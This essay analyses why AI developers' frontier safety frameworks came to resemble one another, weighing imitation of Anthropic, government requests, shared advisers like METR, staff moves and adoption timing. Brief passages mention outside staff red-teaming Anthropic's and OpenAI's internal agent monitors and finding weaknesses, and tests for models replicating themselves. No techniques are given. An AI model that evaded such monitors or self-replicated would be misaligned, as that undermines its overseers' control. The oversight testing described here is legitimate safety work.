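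OpenAI's reply to the British government offers one explanation for its safety framework that doesn't involve Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. The board had reviewed GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI said that the board had some of the features people associated with responsible scaling policies, and that the company was using lessons from the GPT-4 review to design the new framework. This gives some support to OpenAI's later claim that the framework grew out of its own experience. However, Microsoft sat on the same board and published nothing comparable until 2025.

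In the same reply, OpenAI also wrote that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's capabilities can jump without a significant increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. So by late October, OpenAI was contrasting its policy with an idea that Anthropic had put into practice five weeks earlier, though it mentioned neither Anthropic nor METR and may have been thinking of METR's original proposal instead. The reply as a whole makes it likely that OpenAI would eventually have written some kind of framework without Anthropic, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have done so by December.

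A larger study shows how differently companies can respond to the same official demands. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They assessed all sixteen signatories using only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

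The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and non-members 41%. This gap could reflect the forum's influence or the kind of company that joins it.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of them got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they report. The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, though many earned these marks only because they made no models that generate either.

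If a common request produced common behaviour, the scores should be closer together than this. Some of the spread has causes other than unwillingness to comply. Several signatories hardly develop models of their own and so have few weights to guard, Apple signed a year after the first group, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. More importantly for this question, the study does not measure what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because the commitments were closer to how they already worked. If that is right, some of the apparent compliance would have happened without the White House's request.

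### Customers, insurers and investors

Customers, insurers and investors can press a company as well as governments can. A bank might refuse to buy from a developer without a safety framework, an insurer might charge it more, or an investor might make a framework a condition of funding. Such pressure could reach several companies at once and leave them with similar policies. There is little direct evidence for it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a customer, an insurer or an investor when explaining why it wrote its compliance framework. OpenAI lists international standards, frontier safety laws, industry best practice and METR's proposal as its influences.

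There is better evidence that customers care about ordinary security. OpenAI told the British government that customers could read its security audits through an online portal, and its compliance framework cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2, standards that corporate buyers commonly look for. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen companies reported what their models could do and attributed this to market forces. That is plausible, since a list of capabilities is also an advertisement, but a company would find it much harder to advertise a threshold at which it would stop selling its product.

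The Deployment Safety Board comes closest to showing investor involvement, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor as well as its partner. OpenAI did not say whether Microsoft had insisted on the board. A contract, insurance questionnaire or investor's letter that included a request for capability thresholds would be much stronger evidence of commercial pressure.

### Models that became dangerous at about the same time

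Companies can also respond alike because they face the same problem with their technology. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI applied its own stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks for the user. Both companies acted because they could no longer confidently rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither claimed to have shown that they could.

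Similar capabilities could easily explain the timing. The two companies train their models in similar ways and release new ones at a similar pace. If both set a threshold at meaningful help to a novice, their models should approach it within months of each other, even if neither company is watching the other. OpenAI also had its own reasons to worry about weapons well before Anthropic published a policy. When it tested GPT-4 before release, people researching weapons questions sometimes finished several hours sooner with the model than with a search engine, and their answers were no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was not enough by itself to let someone build a weapon, but it made obscure information easier to find.

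Capabilities explain the timing better than they explain the rules. A model's knowledge of virology does not determine whether a company should set its threshold at helping novices, or whether it should act when its tests are inconclusive. Those rules came from the companies' frameworks, so any borrowing between the frameworks would carry over into the safeguards. Anthropic's example could also have influenced OpenAI's decision in July. By then, OpenAI could see that a close competitor had released its best model with strict biological safeguards and remained in business, which may have made a cautious decision easier to defend internally.

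Running the same biology tests on both companies' models would help separate these explanations. If ChatGPT agent did about as well as Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's previous models did much worse, capability alone could explain why OpenAI acted when it did. If OpenAI had already released an equally capable model without the safeguards, Anthropic's example would be a more plausible reason for the change.

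### Where officials got the idea

People who favor the imitation explanation can reasonably reply that if officials took their ideas from Anthropic's policy, then Anthropic influenced the other companies indirectly, through the pressure those officials applied. The British request is the best place to look for evidence of this.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, the month of Donelan's request. Anthropic also sent the government its answers in a letter dated 5 October (*Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*). Three weeks later, the British press release called responsible capability scaling a new framework that "several" companies were already putting into action, though only Anthropic had published one. The officials wrote that they had worked with companies, academics and civil society throughout the drafting of their paper. Anthropic's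 chief executive then presented the policy at the summit (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In its *Policy Recap Q4 2023*, Anthropic hoped that the policy would guide other developers and serve as "a prototype for potential regulatory approaches". Six months after the summit, thresholds and a commitment to stop were part of the Seoul promise.

Anthropic therefore had a chance to influence the officials, and wanted to, and they eventually asked for something very similar to its policy. But there is no evidence of where the officials got the idea. They could have taken it from METR, which proposed it first. In that case, Anthropic mainly helped by showing that a company would adopt it.

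The influence may even have run the other way, from the British government to Anthropic. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its answer to the government, Anthropic welcomes the government's support for the idea and says that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It continues, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023." "This" most naturally refers to Anthropic's own view that such policies are needed. But if it refers to the government's support, the early adopter was itself responding to official pressure. The text and exact date of Donelan's request would help to decide between these readings.

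The route through California is easier to trace but less direct. The committee's analysis names three inspirations for SB 53, none of them a company's policy: an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, the EU's AI Act, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). As the committee quotes it, the report argues for transparency partly from the history of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. Legislators could have accepted that argument without having seen a safety framework. The list also shows that governments borrow from one another, so similar laws in Brussels and Sacramento are not two independent judgements that frameworks are a good idea.

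Company practice still influenced the law in at least two ways. One was lobbying. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee listed among the bill's supporters. A legislator who hears that the leading companies already publish frameworks can vote to require them without much fear of driving those companies away. The other was the law's text, which requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a company that wants to comply has to look at what its competitors do.

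By 2025, official requirements were also shaping the templates that companies could copy. METR (2025) based its sample framework primarily on the European code and secondarily on the common elements of company policies. A developer that starts from this sample is responding to regulators and, less directly, to the companies that published policies before there were any rules.

When a law mediates company A's influence on company B, the question "what would B have done if A had not adopted?" can have two answers, depending on whether we hold the law fixed. If we do, A's example probably made almost no further difference to OpenAI's decision to have a compliance framework in 2026. If we let the law change too, we also have to consider whether California would have required safety frameworks if no company had ever published one. A legislature worried about AI would probably have required some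 kind of disclosure, but it might well have chosen something other than a framework built around thresholds that each company sets for itself.

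## The case that shared advisers and staff spread the practice

Holden Karnofsky helped design responsible scaling policies before he worked for any company that had one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that in 2023 he collaborated with METR, then called ARC Evals, to "develop and pitch the basic idea". About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it, and he joined full-time in January 2025. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. If a few well-connected people like him took the same idea to several companies, the frameworks would resemble one another even if the companies ignored one another.

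Karnofsky does not name the companies he and METR approached, but he hoped many major developers would adopt the same protections, because governments could then require them more easily. METR's general proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), called it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within "a few months". So the people behind the idea were trying to spread it from the start, and they got what they had hoped for when OpenAI's framework appeared less than three months later.

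### Where Anthropic's policy came from

Anthropic gives METR, then called ARC Evals, a large share of the credit for its policy. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Christiano had led research on language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, which ARC Evals was then part of. When it announced the policy, Anthropic also recognised ARC Evals for originating the framework "which inspired our approach". A company has little reason to share credit for a policy it is proud of, so these statements are strong evidence that the idea did not begin with Anthropic alone.

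METR published its proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. The proposal has the same if-then structure as the later frameworks and asks developers to let outsiders check that they keep their commitments. METR offered sample language for each component and credited Christiano with much of the content and design.

Some of Anthropic's policy does not appear in METR's outline, including the numbered AI Safety Levels it used to sort models. Anthropic modelled these loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. METR's influence is easiest to see in the tests for autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself without human help. Anthropic developed these tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, and set the threshold at a 50% success rate across a list of tasks.

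Anthropic may also have had part of the idea before METR published anything. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible*, quotes an Anthropic announcement from 8 March 2023. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only "if safety standards can be met", and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. METR was already testing Claude and GPT-4 around that time. The two organisations could easily have worked out the idea together, in which case there may be no clear answer to which had it first.

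### Ideas already in circulation by May 2023

By the spring of 2023, specialists were already familiar with much of what the later frameworks would contain. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and for any tendency to use them harmfully. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security. Their list of dangerous capabilities included cyberattacks, help with weapons, persuasion and self-proliferation.

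The paper's 21 authors worked for many of the organisations that would later write or influence frameworks. Most of the company authors were at Google DeepMind, but Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were at OpenAI and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. Christiano, of METR's parent organisation, was also an author. So that organisation and three future adopters each had a co-author on the same proposal four months before Anthropic published its framework.

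This matters most for Google DeepMind, because Allan Dafoe, another co-author of the 2023 paper, was one of the three people who announced the company's framework a year later (Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). Google DeepMind therefore had an in-house source for the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities and didn't need to take it from Anthropic. But the 2023 paper did not contain a finished company policy with fixed thresholds and matching protections.

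For the other paper from that month, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from the companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. Of these, 51 (55%) responded. On average, the respondents agreed with every statement. For five practices, including dangerous capability evaluations, outside audits and red-teaming, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly.

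These figures probably overstate the agreement among AI specialists in general, since the researchers chose whom to ask and people who cared about safety may have been more likely to reply. The two papers also aren't independent, because Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, both at the research organisation GovAI, helped write both. Counting the papers as two separate signs of consensus would therefore run into Galton's problem again. However, the shared-source account attributes diffusion to this kind of small, closely connected group.

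But if nearly all the experts surveyed at these companies already favoured testing for dangerous capabilities in May 2023, their agreement alone cannot explain why Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and Amazon published its own in February 2025. The experts may have determined what a framework would contain without having much say in whether their employer adopted one.

### Which companies METR advised

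METR's *Response to Request for Information* (March 2025), a submission to the US government, claimed that the organisation had "advised many of the leading AI developers" on their frameworks. It did not name the developers or give dates. The companies' own documents supply some of the missing details.

| Company | Public link with METR | Did METR advise on the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice" in September 2023 | Yes |
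| G42 | Named METR as a collaborator in February 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Linked to METR's proposal in December 2023; had METR test GPT-4 | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Cited METR's proposal in May 2024; worked with METR on trial risk assessments | Not stated |
| Meta and Amazon | Worked with METR on trial risk assessments | Not stated |

G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, is the clearest case among the later adopters. It released its framework on 6 February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*). G42 wrote that it had built the framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR", and in its press release it credited both with helping to shape its governance and its strategies for reducing risk. Anthropic and G42 therefore shared an adviser, METR, which could explain some of the resemblance between their policies. But by 2025, METR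 had had more than sixteen months to learn from Anthropic's experience, so some of its advice to G42 may have come from Anthropic.

The evidence for OpenAI is suggestive. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI recognised other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked those words to METR's general proposal, not to Anthropic's policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* notes that OpenAI's document has much the same structure as METR's outline. OpenAI's drafters had evidently seen the proposal, and they almost certainly knew of Anthropic's policy as well, because METR's post mentions it.

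Google DeepMind's citations are even less help, because a reader could use them to support any of the three explanations. The first footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists the British government's paper, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's. By the third version, Google DeepMind had added publications from the Frontier Model Forum, where the companies meet.

METR's *Featured Research* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as former partners in the trial risk assessments, but testing a company's model is different from helping it write a policy. An evaluator might well discuss both with the same people, but a dated email or an acknowledgement would be needed to show that this happened before the company had settled on its framework.

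METR's published templates came too late to explain most of this history. The current version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) dates from August 2025, and METR had already counted twelve company frameworks that March. The template matters more for companies that have yet to publish a framework, because METR released the text into the public domain and anyone may copy it without credit. Another METR template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. It starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and leaves placeholders for the details. Two small companies that filled in this template would have very similar policies, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that one had copied the other.

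METR, like Anthropic, has an interest in the answer. It depends on donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. Donors like to hear that an organisation has changed an industry. The acknowledgements from Anthropic and G42 are better evidence than METR's general claim because they come from the companies that took the advice.

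### The same advisers and the governments

METR may also have been one source of the government pressure. In September 2023 it wrote that it had been consulting with "several parties" on responsible scaling, and a footnote to those words cites statements by a California state senator, Britain's Michelle Donelan and Anthropic. The natural reading is that METR had advised Donelan's officials, though it does not explicitly say so.

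If METR did advise the British government, it probably influenced the request for "responsible capability scaling" directly, and Anthropic probably had less influence on that request than the sequence of dates suggests. METR would then have influenced both Anthropic and the British government separately, and the government's request reached the other companies.

METR's government work has grown since then. It partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the code of practice. Companies that take METR's advice and companies that follow the European code may therefore be drawing on some of the same people. So a researcher who treated advice and regulation as unrelated causes would probably misjudge both.

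### People who change employers

An employee who changes companies can bring knowledge that isn't in any published policy. Someone who has run a company's dangerous-capability tests knows which ones gave useless results, how long they delayed a release, and which executives objected. Even if a confidentiality agreement stops them from sharing the details, they bring a view of what developers normally do. If they take charge of safety at the new company, they can act on that view without persuading anyone to read a competitor's document.

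Several such people have moved between the leading companies. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Jack Clark, its policy director, left around the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, joined Anthropic in May 2024. In the other direction, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in early 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, the job most closely tied to its safety framework.

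None of these moves explains the first wave of adoption. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI more than two years before either company had a framework, so at most they took shared worries and habits of thought with them. Leike and Scandinaro moved after both companies had published. Of these moves, Scandinaro's is the most likely to have carried a practice from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI did publish its compliance framework a few months later, but the law already required one.

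Hiring can also be a result of adoption. A company that has decided to take severe risks seriously will look for someone with experience, and most such people work for its competitors. The new employee's arrival then coincides with a change that was coming anyway. To show that the person made a difference, a researcher would want to find something in the later policy that was missing from the company's plans before the hire.

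An employee who moves from company A to company B can look like an adviser to both from outside, since each has worked with two companies. The two cases differ in what would have happened if A had never adopted the practice. An employee who learned to run a safeguard at A and then introduced it at B would not have learned it without A's adoption, so B imitated A through that employee. An adviser who had worked out the safeguard independently would have recommended it to B anyway, so the adviser is a source shared by both companies.

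The same person can be an outside adviser at one time and a channel for one company's influence later. Karnofsky developed his 2023 knowledge of responsible scaling policies outside Anthropic, and any company that he and METR approached then could have learned it from them. He has since learned about the cost of running Anthropic's safeguards from Anthropic itself. If another company redesigned its policy after reading his account of version 3.0, Anthropic would have influenced it, even though Karnofsky was once an outside adviser.

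### Shared directors and takeover defences

Sociologists have studied this kind of transmission with much better data. In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s*, Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve (1997) examined how two defensive practices spread among the largest American companies during a decade of hostile takeovers. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder acquires too large a stake, which makes the takeover much more expensive. A golden parachute is a contract that pays executives generously if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

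Many of these companies had directors in common. Davis and Greve estimated how a company's rate of adoption depended on earlier adopters that shared a director with it and on earlier adopters in the same metropolitan area, allowing for differences between the companies. Poison pills spread quickly, mainly through shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly through local companies. Davis and Greve linked the difference to how legitimate each practice seemed to its adopters.

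The poison pill is a good comparison because it also started with an adviser. Martin Lipton, a New York takeover lawyer, devised it in the early 1980s, and any large company could hire a lawyer to draft one. Yet a company's ties to earlier adopters still made a difference, which a shared source alone would not explain. This suggests that directors were more willing to adopt a lawyer's invention after they had seen it at work on another board. So Anthropic's adoption could still have influenced OpenAI, even though the original idea came from METR.

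The comparison has limits. Companies that share a director may also share an industry, a bank or a law firm, and a statistical model can control only for similarities recorded in its data. Davis and Greve also had data on hundreds of companies, whereas there are only twelve safety frameworks to study. The two practices they studied spread by different routes in the same companies, so there is no good reason to assume that publishing a framework, guarding model weights and giving access to evaluators all spread in the same way.

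### Whether the adviser needed a willing first company

Even if METR and Anthropic are right about where the idea came from, defenders of the early adopter can reply that someone still had to adopt it first. When Anthropic acted, the Shevlane paper and the expert survey had been public for four months, and no company had yet published a framework based on their recommendations. Karnofsky observes that regulators are much more willing to require practices that developers already follow, because they worry about what is feasible. A cautious company board would presumably also be more willing to adopt a practice that another developer already follows.

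China offers a partial test. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a framework that the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a template for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross, with thresholds for biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. Nearly a year later, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still had no public framework. Neither a detailed draft nor Anthropic's example had been enough to get these companies to publish one. Their government had not required such policies either, so it is hard to say which missing factor mattered.

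An adviser and an early adopter may both have helped spread a newer practice, letting outsiders test a company's internal monitoring. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents internally, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR may have offered both companies the same service, or OpenAI may have agreed more readily because Anthropic had already let outsiders in and published the results without much damage. If OpenAI's managers asked METR's staff how the first exercise had gone, the staff would know which explanation is right.

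How much the first company matters depends on how many others were ready to take its place. Suppose METR had pitched its idea to *k* other companies, and each had an independent probability *p* of adopting it within a year if Anthropic refused. The chance that at least one would have done so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If three other companies each had a 30% chance of publishing a framework without Anthropic going first, the chance that at least one would have done so is about 66%. Anthropic would then have made the first framework appear earlier, but one would probably have appeared anyway. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the companies decide independently. If all three were waiting for a competitor to move first, the chance could be close to zero, however much their staff liked the idea. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why two people who agree that METR invented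 the policy can disagree about whether Anthropic's decision was important.

METR's records from the summer of 2023 could largely settle whether it needed Anthropic to adopt a policy first. A list of the companies it approached, with dates and replies, would show whether another developer had agreed to adopt a policy before knowing that Anthropic would. An approved plan with a publication date would be especially good evidence, because companies often express interest in proposals they never carry out. If companies instead asked what Anthropic was going to do, or turned METR down and came back after 19 September, then METR did need Anthropic to go first. The answer would also affect how to divide the credit between METR and Anthropic.

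## What the order and timing of adoption can show

Without inside records from 2023, the easiest evidence to obtain is companies' publication dates, which can rule out some explanations. For example, Anthropic cannot have copied its September 2023 policy from the framework OpenAI published that December. But publishing first doesn't show that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, because some company had to be first whether or not the others were copying.

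A quick follower isn't surprising either. Suppose the other eleven companies had chosen their publication dates independently and at random over the eighteen months after Anthropic's policy took effect. Any particular company would have a one in six chance of publishing within the first three months. The chance that at least one of the eleven would do so is

1 − (5/6)^11 ≈ 0.87.

Real companies don't choose dates this way, but the calculation illustrates a common mistake, which is to look at the dates, pick the company that followed soonest, and then ask how likely that company was to follow so soon by chance. The one in six figure is valid for OpenAI only if there was a reason to single it out beforehand, such as its rivalry with Anthropic.

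### Plans, decisions and publication

A company starts work on a framework and decides to adopt it before publishing it, but outsiders usually learn only the publication date. If company B had already decided to adopt a framework when company A published its own, A's publication could not have caused that decision, though it could still have changed B's text or led B to publish sooner.

Anthropic mentioned its plan to tie public commitments to a capability threshold in one sentence of a long essay, *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The sentence ends a passage on the danger that a safety-minded company might speed up the technology it worries about. Anthropic gave no date beyond "the near future" and described no draft, so it's unclear how far the work had got.

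Anthropic's later statement to the British government left some doubt about whether official support had motivated its policy. But Anthropic had announced the plan in March, six months before the government's request, so the request cannot have given Anthropic the idea, although it may have affected when Anthropic published the policy.

In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, which would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The policy would cover tests for dangerous capabilities, protective actions, and internal oversight. OpenAI had already chosen four kinds of danger for the team to track: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that replicate themselves. It was still recruiting for the team and offered prizes for ideas about less obvious dangers. OpenAI connected the work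 to the White House commitments and the British summit, but did not mention Anthropic.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal work | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public statement of the plan | 8 March 2023 | October 2023 | About seven months |
| Final decision to adopt | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 | Three months |

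Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more than twice as long if we count from the announcements of the plans instead of from publication. OpenAI took about two months to publish after its announcement, while Anthropic took more than six. OpenAI may have worked faster because it could look at Anthropic's policy, or it may have announced its plan at a later stage of the work.

A document's text can be later than the date on it. OpenAI's reply to the British government is dated 26 October 2023, but the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, calls the policy the "Preparedness Framework". OpenAI used that name in December, but not in its October announcement. It may have been using both names, or it may have edited the reply later. If it edited the reply, its explanation for avoiding the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" could also have been written after October, and would then be poor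 evidence of what OpenAI was thinking before it published. An archived copy from October would show whether the text has changed.

### How much a three-month gap should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how strongly a gap between two dates supports copying. The odds of copying after seeing the gap are

prior odds × P(gap | copying) / P(gap | rival explanation),

where the prior odds are the odds before seeing it. The fraction compares how well the two explanations predict the gap. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

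Suppose first that both companies faced the same summit deadline. A three-month gap has a probability of 0.5 if B copied A, and 0.6 if both were just meeting the deadline. The ratio is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Someone who started with even odds would now put the odds of copying at 0.83 to 1, a probability of about 45%. The gap is therefore only slight evidence against copying.

Now suppose there was no deadline, and B, working independently, would have had only a 0.1 probability of publishing at that point. The probability under copying is still 0.5, so the ratio is 5. Even odds of copying become 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Starting odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 4, or about 56%.

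Copying predicts the three-month gap equally well in both cases. The answers differ because the cases differ in what B would have done without A, so anyone who uses the dates to argue for imitation has to spend most of the argument on that question.

OpenAI's position in 2023 was somewhere between these cases. It had answered the British government's pre-summit request by late October, and no official deadline required a framework in December. But OpenAI had already announced that it was writing one, so it was fairly likely to publish within a few months even without further influence from Anthropic. The ratio for the December date is probably well below 5. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic's policy prompted the October announcement.

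### Work that began before the first publication

The most direct test of the dates is whether company B started work before company A published. If it did, A's publication did not start that work. OpenAI's October announcement doesn't show this, because it came about five weeks after Anthropic's policy. Five weeks is short, but a large company in a hurry could choose a team leader and settle on four categories of risk in that time. A budget request or draft from August 2023 would be much better evidence that OpenAI started before Anthropic's policy came out.

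An OpenAI draft from August would show that Anthropic's September policy had not started OpenAI's work, but it wouldn't exclude Anthropic's influence entirely. Anthropic's March essay had given competitors six months' notice, and someone at OpenAI could have read it and suggested doing something similar. Only work from before 8 March would exclude that possibility, and even that work could have followed private discussions between the two companies' staff.

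The test can also fail because companies abandon projects. B's safety team might spend a year on a policy that its managers don't intend to approve, until A publishes one and they change their minds. B would have started the work independently, but its adoption of the policy would depend on A. To detect this, a researcher would need to know when B wrote its first draft and whether its managers had approved a publication date before A published.

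Outsiders rarely see early work, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that no work was under way. If OpenAI had not been hiring and preparing for a summit in October 2023, it might have announced nothing until December.

### Bunching before a deadline

A shared deadline should make companies publish close together shortly before it and then stop. The Seoul promise set its deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, nine months in advance, so the expected timing of a cluster was known beforehand and doesn't have to be picked out of the record afterwards.

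Seven of the twelve companies published in the first quarter of 2025. If the eleven companies after Anthropic had each picked one of the nine quarters from October 2023 to December 2025 at random, the chance of seven or more picking the first quarter of 2025 would be about 1 in 22,000, so coincidence is a very poor explanation. The list in Bengio and colleagues includes companies from the United States, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so a single national law or customer is unlikely to have caused the cluster.

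The deadline explains the sudden stop in adoption after March 2025 better than imitation does. Imitation could also produce a cluster, if each new framework increased the pressure on the companies that still had none. But that pressure should have been strongest once twelve companies had published, and no other company published a framework for the rest of the year.

Within the cluster, G42 released its framework on 6 February. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), the first of xAI's two drafts is dated 10 February, the day the summit opened. Four days is hardly enough time to read a competitor's policy, decide to respond and write one. G42 and xAI probably didn't prompt each other to publish, although both could have drawn on the five frameworks that were public by the end of 2024.

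This test doesn't show why a company wanted a framework or where it found the contents. A company that decided in the autumn of 2024 to imitate Anthropic might have delayed its announcement until the summit, where more people would notice it. Its policy would then fall inside the cluster even though the company wrote it to imitate Anthropic.

A deadline can also lead a company to release a document before it has finished the policy. xAI dated its second draft 20 February, and Zhu found only one material change from the first. The final version came in August. If the deadline mainly affected when xAI released a draft, counting February as its adoption date exaggerates the summit's effect.

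Companies that never faced the deadline would make a useful comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not made the Seoul promise, and neither published a framework. This fits the deadline explanation. But both are Chinese, with a different government and different customers, and eight companies that did make the promise also failed to publish one.

### The shape of the adoption curve

Researchers who have only the dates of adoption sometimes look at how adoption speeds up and slows down. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2009) compared several explanations for adoption and showed that each implies a characteristic pattern in the adoption curve, the share *p* of a population that has adopted by a given time. Much of the pattern remains even when the adopters differ greatly from one another.

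| Why someone adopts | Rate of adoption | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia: they act on the same news after a delay | λ(1 − *p*) | Fastest at the start, then slower throughout |
| Contagion: they meet an adopter or hear from an outside source | (λ*p* + γ)(1 − *p*) | Can be S-shaped, but cannot accelerate after half have adopted |
| Social threshold: enough others have adopted | λ(*F*(*p*) − *p*) | Can accelerate sharply and then stall |
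| Social learning: earlier adopters have had good enough results | λ(*F*(*r*) − *p*) | Slows at first, and may accelerate later |

Here λ is the speed at which people respond or, in the contagion model, the rate at which they hear from earlier adopters, and γ is the rate at which they hear from outside. *F* is the share of the population whose threshold has been reached. In the social-learning model, *F* depends on *r*, the total experience that earlier adopters have built up, so adoption slows at first because the earliest adopters need time to produce results.

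In inertia, the simplest form of convergent response, every company reacts to one event at its own pace and ignores the other companies. The spread of safety frameworks does not fit this pattern. If the companies had all been reacting to something that happened in 2023, adoption should have been fastest near the beginning, but it sped up. Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise, two had a framework at the end of 2023, five at the end of 2024 and twelve at the end of March 2025.

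Contagion at a constant rate also fits poorly. It requires the hazard, the chance that a company without a framework adopts one in a given period, to fall relative to the share of companies that already have one. At the start of 2024, 10% of companies had frameworks, and three of the other eighteen adopted one that year, or about 4% a quarter. At the start of 2025, 25% had frameworks, and seven of the other fifteen adopted one in the first quarter, or 47%. The hazard divided by the share of adopters therefore rose from about 0.4 to 1.9.

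The social-threshold model fits the curve better, because adoption in that model can surge as each new adopter persuades others, then stall when none of the remaining companies has a low enough threshold. That could explain a surge to twelve companies followed by a halt, but so could a deadline that twelve companies met and eight missed. So we can't use the curve to distinguish this form of imitation from this form of convergent response.

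More data might not solve the problem. Kandler and Steele showed that the typical adoption curve for a new technology may fit either social learning or differences in people's thresholds for adopting. Young plots two S-shaped curves that look almost the same, only one of which could come from contagion. He calls this kind of comparison "not an identification strategy" and no substitute for data on individual adopters.

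His models also assume a large population whose members meet at random, but there are few leading AI companies, and they know one another and watch particular rivals. The curve also depends on which companies we count. If we count only the twelve that eventually published, adoption reaches 100% in March 2025 and the stall disappears.

### Revisions that follow a rival's revision

Companies keep revising their frameworks, which gives researchers more dates to compare. If company B tends to revise soon after company A does, B may be responding to A. But Anthropic revises so often that many of other companies' revisions would follow one of its own by chance.

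According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued new versions of its safety policy in October 2024, March and May 2025, and February, April (twice) and May 2026. Of the 21 months from November 2024 to July 2026, 13 fall within the three months after one of these revisions, so a competitor that chose a month at random would appear to follow Anthropic 62% of the time. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's and Meta's of April 2026 all fall in those 13 months, but this is weak evidence of imitation because chance alone would produce so many matches. A fairer test would compare how often competitors revised shortly after Anthropic with how often they revised shortly before.

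It helps to check whether companies revised their frameworks in the same direction. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and traced how individual commitments changed between versions. When Anthropic moved to version 3.0 in February 2026, it weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments and strengthened four. Google DeepMind's revision two months later weakened, removed or relocated six and strengthened ten. For Meta's revision, the figures were eleven and thirteen. So Google DeepMind and Meta did not follow Anthropic in loosening their frameworks overall. They could still have copied a particular change, such as a weaker pledge to pause, so a researcher should test one provision at a time.

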